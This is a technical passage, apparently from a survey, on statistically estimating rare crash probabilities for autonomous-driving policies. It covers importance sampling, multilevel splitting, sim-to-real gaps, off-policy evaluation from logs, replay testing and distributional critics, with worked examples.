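O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, stated the problem in a general form. Let x stand for everything random in a rollout, such as the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of other drivers. A base distribution P₀ describes how likely each x is in normal traffic. A safety score f(x) is low when the rollout was dangerous, and the assessor wants the probability that it falls to some level ℓ or below:

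$$p=P_0\big(f(X)\le \ell\big).$$

O'Kelly and colleagues used the smallest time to collision in the rollout as their score. An assessor who measures harm as H can set f = −H, which makes p an exceedance probability.

Plain sampling draws N rollouts from P₀ and takes the share at or below ℓ. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} .$$

For p = 10⁻⁶, a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 million runs.

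### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Suppose a fast car is hidden behind the building on one crossing in 1,000. The policy crashes on 1% of those crossings and never on any others, so p is 10⁻⁵. Plain sampling would need 10 million runs for a 10% standard error.

Now the assessor puts a fast car in half of the crossings, which is 500 times its normal frequency. Each crash then counts as 1/500 of a crash. In 19,900 runs the assessor can expect about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 19,900, or about 10⁻⁵. The standard error is again 10%, with one five-hundredth as many runs.

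In general, the assessor samples from a new distribution with density p_θ and gives each run an importance weight:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(X_i)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X_i)\le\ell\},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)} .$$

Here p₀ is the density of normal traffic, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for a dangerous run and 0 otherwise. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac1N\Big(E_0\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\le\ell\}\big]-p^2\Big),$$

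where E₀ is the average over normal traffic. It is small when the dangerous runs have small weights, meaning that the new distribution produces them much more often than normal traffic does. The ideal distribution would produce only dangerous runs, in their normal proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer, but constructing this distribution requires knowing p already.

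The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal in rounds:

1. Run a batch of rollouts, starting with normal traffic, and rank them by safety score.
2. Set a temporary level that only the worst 1%, say, fall below. Once that level would be below ℓ, use ℓ itself.
3. Adjust the parameters θ so that the new distribution fits those worst runs as closely as possible, counting each by its weight.
4. Repeat with a batch from the new distribution.
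5. Choose the best distribution found, draw a fresh final sample from it and compute the weighted estimate.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong even when its reported error is small. Suppose the policy in the example also crashes on one in 200,000 of the crossings without a fast car. The true p is then 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Of the 19,900 runs, 9,950 have no fast car, and there is a 95% chance that none of these ends in a crash. If none does, the estimate is usually close to 10⁻⁵ with a reported error of about 10%, although it misses a third of the crashes. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single extra crash adds 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, making it far too high.

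A guaranteed bound would reveal the problem. With no crash in 9,950 ordinary crossings, the assessor can only conclude that fewer than about one in 3,300 of them end in a crash, which is far weaker than the estimate suggests. A different sampling distribution doesn't solve this in general. Whatever distribution the assessor picks, some set of situations makes up a share p of normal traffic and appears no more often in the new sample. If all the crashes are in that set, detecting them takes as many runs as plain sampling. Saving runs therefore depends on knowing something about where the crashes are, from engineering analysis or from scores that worsen before a crash.

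A standard error is also the wrong kind of bound for a pass or fail verdict. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The assessor sets levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = ℓ, and with L₀ = ∞ the probability becomes a product:

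$$P_0(f\le \ell)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P_0\big(f\le L_k \mid f\le L_{k-1}\big).$$

If each factor is 0.1, the value that *SCARCE* (2026) describes as typical, six levels reach one in a million.

At the junction, the assessor might start with 5,400 crossings in normal traffic and set L₁ so that the worst tenth fall below it. The assessor copies these 540 crossings until there are 5,400 again, then varies the copies with small random changes, such as making a hidden car slightly faster. After each change, the assessor reruns the crossing and rejects the change if the score rises above L₁. A further acceptance rule keeps the copies as likely as they would be in normal traffic. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The assessor then uses the worst tenth of the new crossings to set L₂, and so on.

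If the runs at each level were independent, each level would add (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 5,400), or 1/600, to the relative variance. Six levels would add 0.01, which is a relative standard error of 10%. This would take 32,400 runs, about 1/3,000 of the 100 million that plain sampling needs. In practice, copies resemble the runs they came from, so each needs several changes before it gives much new information. With ten changes per copy, the total rises to about 275,000 runs, or about 1/360 of what plain sampling needs.

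*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) explains that splitting is preferable to the cross-entropy method when a simulation has hundreds of random quantities. With that many, the cross-entropy method's importance weights become numerically unstable, and the assessor has to guess what shape of distribution would fit the dangerous runs. Splitting avoids both problems, and its relative variance grows with log(1/p), compared with 1/p for plain sampling.

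But splitting can find only the kinds of failure that its copies reach. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn that the copies can become trapped near one kind of failure and give an inaccurate probability. They propose choosing the levels so that copies survive in several directions. An assessor can also repeat the procedure from different starting runs and compare the estimates, though every repetition could miss the same failure.

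Both methods work best when the safety score falls gradually as a situation gets worse. Time to collision is a poor score at the blind junction if the simulator computes it only once the cars have a line of sight to each other. The difference between the cars' arrival times at the crossing point would work better, since the simulator tracks both positions throughout.

### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

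O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned policies on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other cars. One policy drove mainly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the other also used camera images. To model normal traffic, the researchers trained several networks to imitate drivers in public recordings of that road. They then fitted a distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so each random draw of weights produced a slightly different style of driving.

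For the lidar policy, they estimated the probability that the time to collision would fall to 0.14 seconds or below. These are their estimates per million rollouts, with standard errors:

| Method | Final runs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |

Depending on the level, the cross-entropy method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous rollouts as plain sampling and reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16. However, this comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) that trained the sampling distribution, which bring the method's total to 600,000. Plain sampling with 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

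The cross-entropy method was more efficient than plain sampling for the camera policy at a level of 0.22 seconds. Training took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 58.7 ± 18.2 per million. Plain sampling with all 70,000 runs would give about two and a half times the variance at that probability. At 0.25 seconds, where dangerous runs were more common, the cross-entropy estimate had a larger standard error than plain sampling with 50,000 runs.

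The learned distribution placed other cars so that they boxed in the tested car, and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Many of the dangerous rollouts were sideswipes, partly because of the score. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car, and a sideswipe brings another car closer to the centre than a rear-end crash does.

A year later, Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system for highways. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and varied the weather and the behaviour of five other cars in ten-second scenes. When estimating how often the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000.

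They then trained a generative network on the failures that splitting had found and used it for importance sampling. This produced severe failures about 1,000 times as often as plain sampling, with about a hundredth of the variance. This comparison did count the splitting runs.

The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 scenes, or one failure per 1,250 miles at 20 metres per second. This is not OpenPilot's crash rate on the road, because it includes near-crashes and the conversion to miles assumes that a scene with five cars close by is typical highway driving. CARLA also had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot have radar, and the simulation left out the human driver who is supposed to supervise.

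Most failures occurred in low sun or heavy rain, and the rain failures were typically about twice as likely as the sun failures. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception network correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner used the network's average position estimate, which had moved forwards, and accelerated into the car. Testing either component separately could have missed this failure.

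### Accelerated testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving software, which crashes often enough to make the search easy. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. A simple car-following rule crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, but the commercial planner crashed in none of 2,000.

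Warner and colleagues then tried two guided searches, each with 1,000 training runs followed by 300 test runs. Adaptive stress testing trains a second policy to choose position errors that cause a collision, and rewards it for choosing likely ones. It produced collisions in 94.6% of the test runs, but they followed similar patterns and needed very unlikely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly retrains a generative network on the least safe 30% of its own samples. It produced only nine collisions, but they were more varied and much more likely. In four of the nine, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

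These results give engineers examples to fix, but they do not show how often the truck would crash. The share of collisions in a guided search mostly depends on how strongly the search favours them. To estimate the probability of a crash from these examples, the assessor would need a weight for each run and some evidence that the search had not missed other kinds of crash.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Their simulator has a learned model of ordinary traffic and a second mode in which other road users make dangerous manoeuvres more often, with the results weighted to correct for this. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of simulation, they estimated 3.01 crashes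 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for human drivers.

They also found faults that no fixed list of scenarios had covered. In a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around an encroaching car, but only when the two cars were in certain relative positions. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction because its prediction module did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a car would run a red light.

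*TeraSim* (2025), the paper on the simulator used in this test, cites earlier work to claim that such methods estimate collision rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The Autoware result is weak evidence for a speedup that large, because a system that crashes every 330 miles doesn't need a method for rare events. It would have about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles of plain simulation. The speedup matters for much safer policies, whose crashes may also be harder to find.

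Industry already uses some of these techniques. In interviews for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing, practitioners reported using splitting and Markov chain Monte Carlo in scenario-based tests. They saw the main limitation as the large number of quantities that vary in a traffic scene.

### When simulated traffic differs from the road

All these estimates depend on P₀. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic drivers or poor rendering. The problem is worse when estimating rare crashes than when estimating averages, because crashes come from the extremes of the traffic model, where recorded data is most sparse.

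O'Kelly and colleagues used recordings that contain only human drivers reacting to one another, and people may react differently to an automated vehicle. The search can also exploit errors in the traffic model by finding drivers who behave as no human would. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far the search could shift the networks' weights, partly to keep the driving human-like. If the limit is too strict, though, the search may miss real but unusual drivers.

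**Sensors and timing.** Warner and colleagues assumed their truck's position errors instead of measuring them. The assumed errors are random and grow with distance, with a standard deviation along the road of 2 metres for a car 50 metres ahead. They treated this as an upper limit for any sensor that meets the specification. But the errors in their model are independent from one time step to the next. A real sensor could stay within the same limit and be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, which might be more dangerous. Norden and colleagues ran OpenPilot's modules in a fixed order so that they could repeat tests exactly, but this also prevented any crash caused by a late message between modules.

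**Scenario frequencies.** *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimated from recorded driving how quickly cars move between states such as fast driving and braking. Only two cases were observed of a car going fast through an intersection and then braking while still fast, which gave a rate of 1,800 per hour spent in the first state. With two observations and the paper's assumption of exponentially distributed times, the 95% confidence interval for this rate is about 220 to 5,000 per hour.

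An assessor can at least test how much this uncertainty matters without rerunning the simulation. If fast hidden cars appear on one crossing in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the weight of each crash in the earlier example doubles, and so does the crash rate. The assessor can repeat the calculation across the plausible range of frequencies and compare the worst result with the threshold.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that ranks driving policies, for adding up failures from ordinary and critical test cases without relating their numbers to how often such cases occur on the road. A policy's score on the leaderboard therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate.

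If the traffic model never generates an event, the event's estimated probability is zero however many simulations the assessor runs. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. Neither study could have reproduced the dragging, because O'Kelly and colleagues ended each simulation at the first crash and Liu and colleagues reset theirs.

Road data can put an upper bound on how common such omissions are. The assessor can check whether the simulator could have generated each serious event in the data. If it could have generated all those recorded in a million miles, then serious events it could not generate occur at most about three times per million miles, at 95% confidence. This bound is higher than the limit of 1.885 injury crashes per million miles calculated earlier. Most of these events might be harmless, but the assessor would need evidence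 for that too.

### Checking a simulator against road data

A basic check compares aggregate statistics from simulated and real traffic. When Liu and colleagues simulated human drivers at Mcity, they got 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash records. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled that of Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues had no comparable road data for traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

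The close match is not an independent test of the simulator, because *TeraSim* describes using real accident data to calibrate how often simulated drivers misbehave. Errors in the simulator can also cancel out. If it had twice as many fast hidden cars as real roads but half as many drivers who fail to give way, it could produce the right crash total for human drivers and the wrong one for a new policy.

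Paired tests check the policy itself. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the same situations in simulation and on the road and compare the two scores. They then correct the average road score by how much the simulated average for those situations differs from the average over a larger set of simulated runs. With n pairs and k additional simulated runs, the variance of the best such estimate is

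$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where F is the road score and ρ is its correlation with the simulated score. With 100 pairs, 10,000 additional simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls by about 80%, so 100 road runs give as much precision as 505 without the simulator. At a correlation of 0.3 it falls by only 9%.

With this design, a poor simulator reduces the saving but does not bias the average. But Luo and colleagues estimate means and do not study tail statistics. A hundred road runs of a reasonably safe policy will contain no crashes, so they cannot show whether simulated crashes predict real ones.

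Simulators can rank policies in the wrong order. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends checking for such reversals, and for policies whose performance falls sharply with small delays or sensor errors. It separates errors in vehicle dynamics, sensing and computing time because the three can interact when a car is close to losing control. This separation is also useful on ordinary roads, where a short delay matters most during emergency braking.

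### What a known gap does to a CVaR claim

Suppose the assessor knows that, for every return g, the probability of a return of g or less differs by at most ε between simulation and road. The CVaR bounds in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* cover this case. The paper applies them to simplified decision models, so using them for a driving simulator is an inference, but the mathematics requires only that the returns have known limits. For α greater than ε, the lower bound has the same form as the DKW bound, except that ε is now the gap between simulation and road instead of the sampling error. The paper also gives an upper bound, which, when α + ε is at most 1, equals the average of the worst fraction α + ε of simulated returns, excluding the worst fraction ε.

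If α is no greater than ε, the entire tail could consist of episodes that the simulator missed, so the lower bound is the worst possible return. The simulation can still show that a policy is bad, but not that its tail is safe.

Policy A crashes once in 10,000 simulated crossings and has a CVaR of 5.98 at α = 0.05. If ε is 0.01, its CVaR on the road could be anywhere from about −196 to 8. A CVaR of at least 0 is guaranteed only if ε is below about 0.0003. Showing that ε is this small by comparing whole distributions would take at least 17 million real crossings, even if the simulator were perfect.

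The paper also allows the gap to vary with the return, which helps if the simulator is less accurate about delays than about crashes. Suppose the gap is at most 0.0001 for returns below 0 and at most 0.01 for higher returns. Policy A's CVaR is then at least 2.4, so the policy would pass.

But the assessor still has to justify the figure of 0.0001. Combined with policy A's simulated crash rate, it implies that at most one in 5,000 real crossings ends in a crash. Showing this directly would take about 15,000 real crossings without a crash, which would make the simulator unnecessary. For the much stricter limits on injuries and deaths, the assessor instead has to check the parts of the simulation for which road data are plentiful, such as how often fast cars approach, how late the sensors detect them and how quickly the vehicle brakes. Even if these parts are accurate, the assessor needs a separate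 argument that the simulated crash rate is accurate, because errors in several parts may occur together.

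## Using recorded driving from another policy

A developer with a new policy often already has recordings of millions of miles driven by the previous policy or by people. These logs come from real roads, so they avoid the errors of a simulated traffic model. But they show what followed the actions of the previous policy or human drivers, and the developer wants to estimate the new policy's return distribution before it drives. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation.

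### Weighting logged episodes

Importance weights corrected for altered traffic in simulation, and here they correct for the change of policy. Let β(a|o) be the probability that the old policy takes action a after observing o, and let π(a|o) be the same probability for the new policy. The weight of a logged episode is the product over its steps:

$$\rho=\prod_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid o_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid o_t)} .$$

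*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this product equals the probability of the whole episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The probabilities of other drivers' movements appear in both and cancel, so nobody has to model the traffic.

Multiplying each return by its weight and averaging gives only the mean. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution function by weighting the count of episodes at or below each return g:

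$$\hat F(g)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le g\}.$$

The VaR and CVaR follow from this function as they do for ordinary rollouts, except that each episode counts as ρ_i/n instead of 1/n.

Suppose the old policy takes the blind junction fast on a random 10% of crossings and creeps through on the rest, while the new policy would go fast on 50%. Fast crossings have the returns and crash rate of policy B, and slow ones those of policy A. A fast crossing in the log then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a slow one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If 100,000 logged crossings contain ten fast crashes and nine slow ones, the new policy's estimated crash rate is

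$$\frac{10\times 5+9\times 0.56}{100{,}000}\approx 0.00055,$$

or about one in 1,800, almost three times the old policy's rate. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is −3.1, compared with 4.2 for the old policy. A limit of 0 would therefore have flagged the new policy before it drove at all. The unequal weights make the estimate noisier, and the 100,000 logs give the crash rate about as precisely as 22,000 rollouts of the new policy would.

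### Bounds from weighted logs

The DKW band from ordinary rollouts doesn't apply here, because each logged episode raises the estimated distribution function by a different amount, and the estimate can exceed 1. Chandak and colleagues instead choose several return levels and compute a confidence interval for the distribution function at each, dividing the error probability δ among them. A distribution function never decreases, so these intervals extend to a band over all returns. This band gives lower bounds on the VaR and CVaR in the same way as the DKW band, and all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

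For single decisions, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, give the width of such a band explicitly:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8\,w_{\max}^2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}},$$

where w_max is the largest possible weight. The error in the CVaR is then at most ε times the range of returns divided by α. With the 100,000 crossings above, w_max = 5 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.094. This is wider than the 5% tail, so the bound gives no information about the CVaR. A second bound uses the average squared weight and reduces ε to 0.032, but the CVaR could still be wrong by about 650 points. No similar formula exists for the VaR, because a tiny change in the distribution can move it a long way. If policy B's crash rate rose from 4.99% to 5.01%, its VaR at α = 0.05 would fall from 9 to −1000.

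Counting crashes is again far more efficient. The new policy's crash probability is at most w_max times the old policy's, so the assessor needs w_max times as many crash-free episodes as in a direct test. About 75,000 crash-free crossings by the old policy are enough to show that the new policy crashes at most once in 5,000 crossings.

### Tests outside driving

Chandak and colleagues tested their estimator on a diabetes treatment simulator, an online recommender system and a simple gridworld navigation task in which the policy saw only part of the state, but not on driving. The estimates came close to the true distribution function, mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR. The guaranteed bounds on the CVaR needed more data than those on the median. Bootstrap bounds, computed by resampling the logs, were much tighter but carry no guarantee. When users' interests changed over time, bounds that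 ignored the change failed to contain the future distribution. Bounds computed from a fleet's summer logs could fail in the same way if the new policy will drive in winter.

The 2021 experiments by Huang and colleagues were also outside driving, using two classification datasets turned into one-step decision problems. Besides plain weighting, they tried a doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predicted distribution and corrects it with weighted data. On one dataset, it reached the same error as plain weighting with about a tenth of the data. On the other, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than plain weighting until the sample grew.

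### Long episodes

Weights multiply from step to step. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action, and at each step the old policy takes the same action with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%. Each agreement multiplies the weight by 1.1, and a single disagreement sets it to zero. After 100 steps, a log that agreed throughout has a weight of

$$1.1^{100}\approx 13{,}800,$$

but only one log in 13,800 will have agreed throughout. Of a million logs, about 73 determine the whole estimate. To show a crash rate of at most one in 5,000, the assessor would need about 206 million crash-free episodes.

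A much larger share of logs is usable when episodes are short. The cautious truck policy of Hoel and colleagues took an average of 24 one-second steps to cross its junction, and at the same rate of agreement, about one log in ten would be usable.

Two policies that both choose at random can also be more similar. If the old policy picks each of two actions half the time and the new one picks them 55% and 45% of the time, a million logs of 100 steps are about as useful as 370,000 rollouts of the new policy. But a 15-minute trip with ten decisions a second has 9,000 steps, so no fleet could record enough trips to equal one rollout.

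A better estimator cannot remove this growth in general. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, every estimator's worst-case error is at least proportional to the square root of the average squared weight divided by n. The paper also extends the doubly robust estimator to episodes with many steps. The extended estimator was more accurate than weighting alone on two 200-step tasks, a gridworld with a cliff and a diabetes simulator, though the model alone could do better with very few logs. Neither task involved driving, and in both the old policy was a mixture of the new policy and random actions, so it tried everything the new policy might do. The guaranteed error bound for the doubly robust estimator still contains w_max raised to the number of steps.

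### The overlap condition

Reweighting works only for actions that the old policy sometimes took. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume an overlap condition, which requires that every action the new policy might take had at least some minimum probability under the old one.

Suppose the old policy in the junction example had always crept. Every log would have a weight of 0.5, and the estimated crash rate would be 0.00005, one eleventh of the true rate. The estimate would miss every fast crash because the logs contain no fast crossings. The assessor can catch this particular error by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.5 here.

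Many driving planners break the condition because they always choose the path with the best score, so that path has probability 1 and every other path has probability 0. Retraining moves most paths by at least a few centimetres, so almost every log gets a weight of zero.

A developer can restore overlap by adding random noise to the actions, but the noise has to be large compared with the difference between the planners. Suppose the steering angles of two planners differ by 0.1 degrees at every step. With independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, the average squared weight after 100 steps is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, it is 2.7, but the fleet would have to steer less accurately on public roads to collect the data.

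Nobody knows the probabilities of a human driver's actions, so the developer has to estimate them, and the estimation errors multiply from step to step. If each estimated ratio is 1% too high, the weight after 100 steps is 2.7 times its correct value.

Human drivers also react to things the sensors miss. Suppose drivers slow down when they notice a child between parked cars, but the child doesn't appear in the sensor data. The cars that kept their speed were then mostly on streets without children, so keeping speed looks safer than it is. Exact action probabilities prevent this bias when the recorded driving comes from an automated policy, but they aren't recorded for human drivers.

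### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to build an interval that should contain a stated share of new outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the weights to only a few steps at a time and uses a learned return distribution for the rest of the episode. Its intervals contained close to the intended 90% of returns in two small artificial problems and in Mountain Car, a standard toy task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained too few returns.

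The coverage guarantee is weak for a test on crashes. It holds only in the limit of large samples, and errors in the weights or in the learned distribution reduce the coverage. It also assumes that returns have a bounded density, which rules out a score that gives every crash exactly −1000. Even an interval that covers exactly 90% of returns could leave out every crash, because the crashes could all fall in the other 10%.

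Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to driving with simulated races between three small cars. One car took random actions 20% of the time in the logs and between 30% and 70% of the time in the test, and they predicted all three cars' positions four time steps ahead. At 70%, ordinary conformal regions contained 93.0% of the outcomes and the corrected regions 95.5%, against a target of 95%. Predicting positions four time steps ahead is very different from predicting the return of a whole episode, however. The correction also relied on the race simulator, whereas a developer with road logs would have to learn a model of the traffic. Kuipers and colleagues found that under larger changes the weights can grow so quickly that the regions become useless.

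### Log replay

Weighting rarely suits real planners, so developers replay the logs instead. In open-loop replay, the policy receives the recorded sensor data and proposes actions, but these don't change the car's recorded path. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, points out that the log therefore fixes the car's progress, so the test cannot show a trade-off between progress and safety.

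Open-loop accuracy can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three policies on 1,500 recorded segments. The policy with the smallest trajectory error (0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394) failed when it had to control the car in simulation. The other two later steered real cars in openpilot, the driver-assistance system that Norden and colleagues tested.

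Other replay tests let the policy move its own simulated car while all other traffic repeats its recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) works this way and lists as its limitation that the other traffic does not react. This can cause crashes that would not happen on a real road, such as when the new policy brakes earlier than the recorded car did and the replayed car behind drives into it. It can also hide dangerous driving. If another driver slowed down to let the recorded car merge, the replay opens the same gap for a new policy that merges much more aggressively.

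In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced the recorded car's path in 2,636 scenarios with a different but feasible one and replayed the other traffic. The car on the new path was in a collision in 83.46% of them. They had selected scenarios that force other drivers to react, so this figure isn't the error rate of ordinary replay, but it shows that a replayed collision proves little once the car has left its recorded path.

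Reactive traffic models avoid this fault, but they make a policy's score depend on the choice of traffic model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces simple rule-based road users with learned ones. On a random set of scenarios, the same recorded human drives score 75.86 with the rule-based traffic and 94.25 with the learned traffic. On a harder set, one planner's score falls from 75.19 to 67.33 with the learned traffic.

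Checking the reactions is difficult because no recording shows what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *ReactDrive* (2026), a model that generates video of reacting traffic, compares its output with real recordings when the car follows its original path. For altered paths it relies partly on human judges, who preferred its videos to those of other models, but their preference is not evidence that real drivers would react the same way.

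### Passing a policy or screening candidates

Weighted logs can support a pass for a short manoeuvre if the old policy chose its actions partly at random, the vehicles recorded the probabilities of those actions, and the largest possible weight is small. The logs must also be independent and match the conditions in which the new policy will drive, and the developer must not have used them to train or select the new policy.

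The largest weight then determines how much driving the test needs. Under the earlier assumption of 0.8 blind junctions per mile, a fleet with Waymo's 271 million miles would have crossed about 217 million. If none of these crossings had caused an injury, they would support the limit of one injury in 4.2 million crossings for any new policy whose maximum weight is no more than about 17. At a ratio of 1.1 per step, the weight reaches 17 after about 29 steps. It is not feasible to test whole trips this way, or a deterministic planner whose paths have changed.

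Log replay can only screen candidate policies. A developer can reject a policy that leaves the road, runs a red light or hits a parked car in replay, because none of these failures depends on how other drivers react. If the policy hits a moving car, the developer needs to rerun the scene with reactive traffic before counting the collision against it. Replay also shows where the old and new policies choose different actions, and those moments are good starting points for simulation.

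A score becomes less reliable for screening policies when developers train on it. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against replayed traffic. Its original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In 42 matched pairs of plans, the wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the mean scores differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that gains from training on the score can turn into losses when a simulator passes the plans through a vehicle controller instead of playing them back exactly. A developer who selects policies by replay should therefore keep some logs and a different scoring rule out of training, and run the policies that pass in closed-loop tests.

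## Return distributions predicted by the policy's own critic

The methods described so far estimate the return distribution from episodes that were run or recorded. Some learned policies also come with a distributional critic, a network that predicts this distribution. An assessor could compute a CVaR from the critic's output in milliseconds, without running an episode.

The critic's predictions are useful while the vehicle is driving. In simulation, policies that use them to choose cautious actions, or to stop when the prediction is too uncertain, often crash less than policies that use only the mean. But the predictions are poor evidence for releasing a policy, because a critic is least reliable about the rare crashes that determine whether the policy meets the risk threshold.

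### Learning a distribution from single steps

An ordinary critic learns Q(s, a), the mean return after action a in state s. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic learns the whole distribution of the random return Z(s, a). Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, state the equation behind it, known as the distributional Bellman equation:

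$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma Z(S',A').$$

The D means that both sides have the same distribution. The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state S′ and action A′, so the critic can learn from a single step. In a technique called bootstrapping, the training algorithm adds the reward to the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state, then moves the old prediction towards the sum. If the algorithm could apply the equation exactly to a fixed policy, each pass would multiply the remaining error by at most γ.

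Critics represent the return distribution in several ways. A categorical critic, such as C51 from 2017, assigns probabilities to a fixed grid of possible returns. Adding a reward and discounting moves the grid points, so the algorithm redistributes the probabilities over the original grid after each step. A quantile critic fixes a set of probability levels, perhaps 32, and learns the return at each one. An implicit quantile network (IQN) also takes the level τ as an input and outputs the return at that level, so one network can estimate any quantile.

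### One quantile update

Suppose a critic predicts the return of "go" at four levels. The vehicle goes and receives a reward of 0. For the next state, the critic predicts returns of −10, 8, 9 and 10, which become targets of −9.5, 7.6, 8.55 and 9.5 with a discount factor of 0.95. Each old estimate θ then moves by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\,\big(\tau_i-\text{share of targets below }\theta_i\big),$$

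where η is the step size, here 0.4.

| Level τ | Old estimate | Share of targets below | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.95 |
| 0.375 | 6 | 0.25 | 6.05 |
| 0.625 | 7 | 0.25 | 7.15 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 0.50 | 8.15 |

The rule follows from the quantile regression loss, ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − **1**{u < 0}), where u is the target minus the estimate. An estimate stops moving on average when the share of targets below it equals τ, which makes it the τ-quantile. Most driving critics use a smoothed version of this loss, which makes updates smaller when the target is close to the estimate.

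Outside the smoothed region, the size of the move depends on whether a target lies below the estimate, not on how far below. A target of −950 would have changed the table no more than the target of −9.5 did. The critic learns how bad a crash is only through the levels low enough to correspond to crashes.

### Choosing actions by CVaR

To estimate CVaR from an IQN, the vehicle draws quantile levels at random between 0 and α, uses the network to predict the return at each level, and averages the predictions. It does this for every available action and takes the one with the highest average. At α = 1, this is the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the highest mean return.

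Hoel and colleagues retrained their truck's network for each α. In dense traffic, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1 cut collisions from 1.7% of episodes to 0.6% and then 0.2%, while the average crossing time rose from 33.0 seconds to 37.0 and then 45.0. Limiting the standard deviation of the predicted return to 2.0 also cut collisions to 0.2%, with less delay and no retraining.

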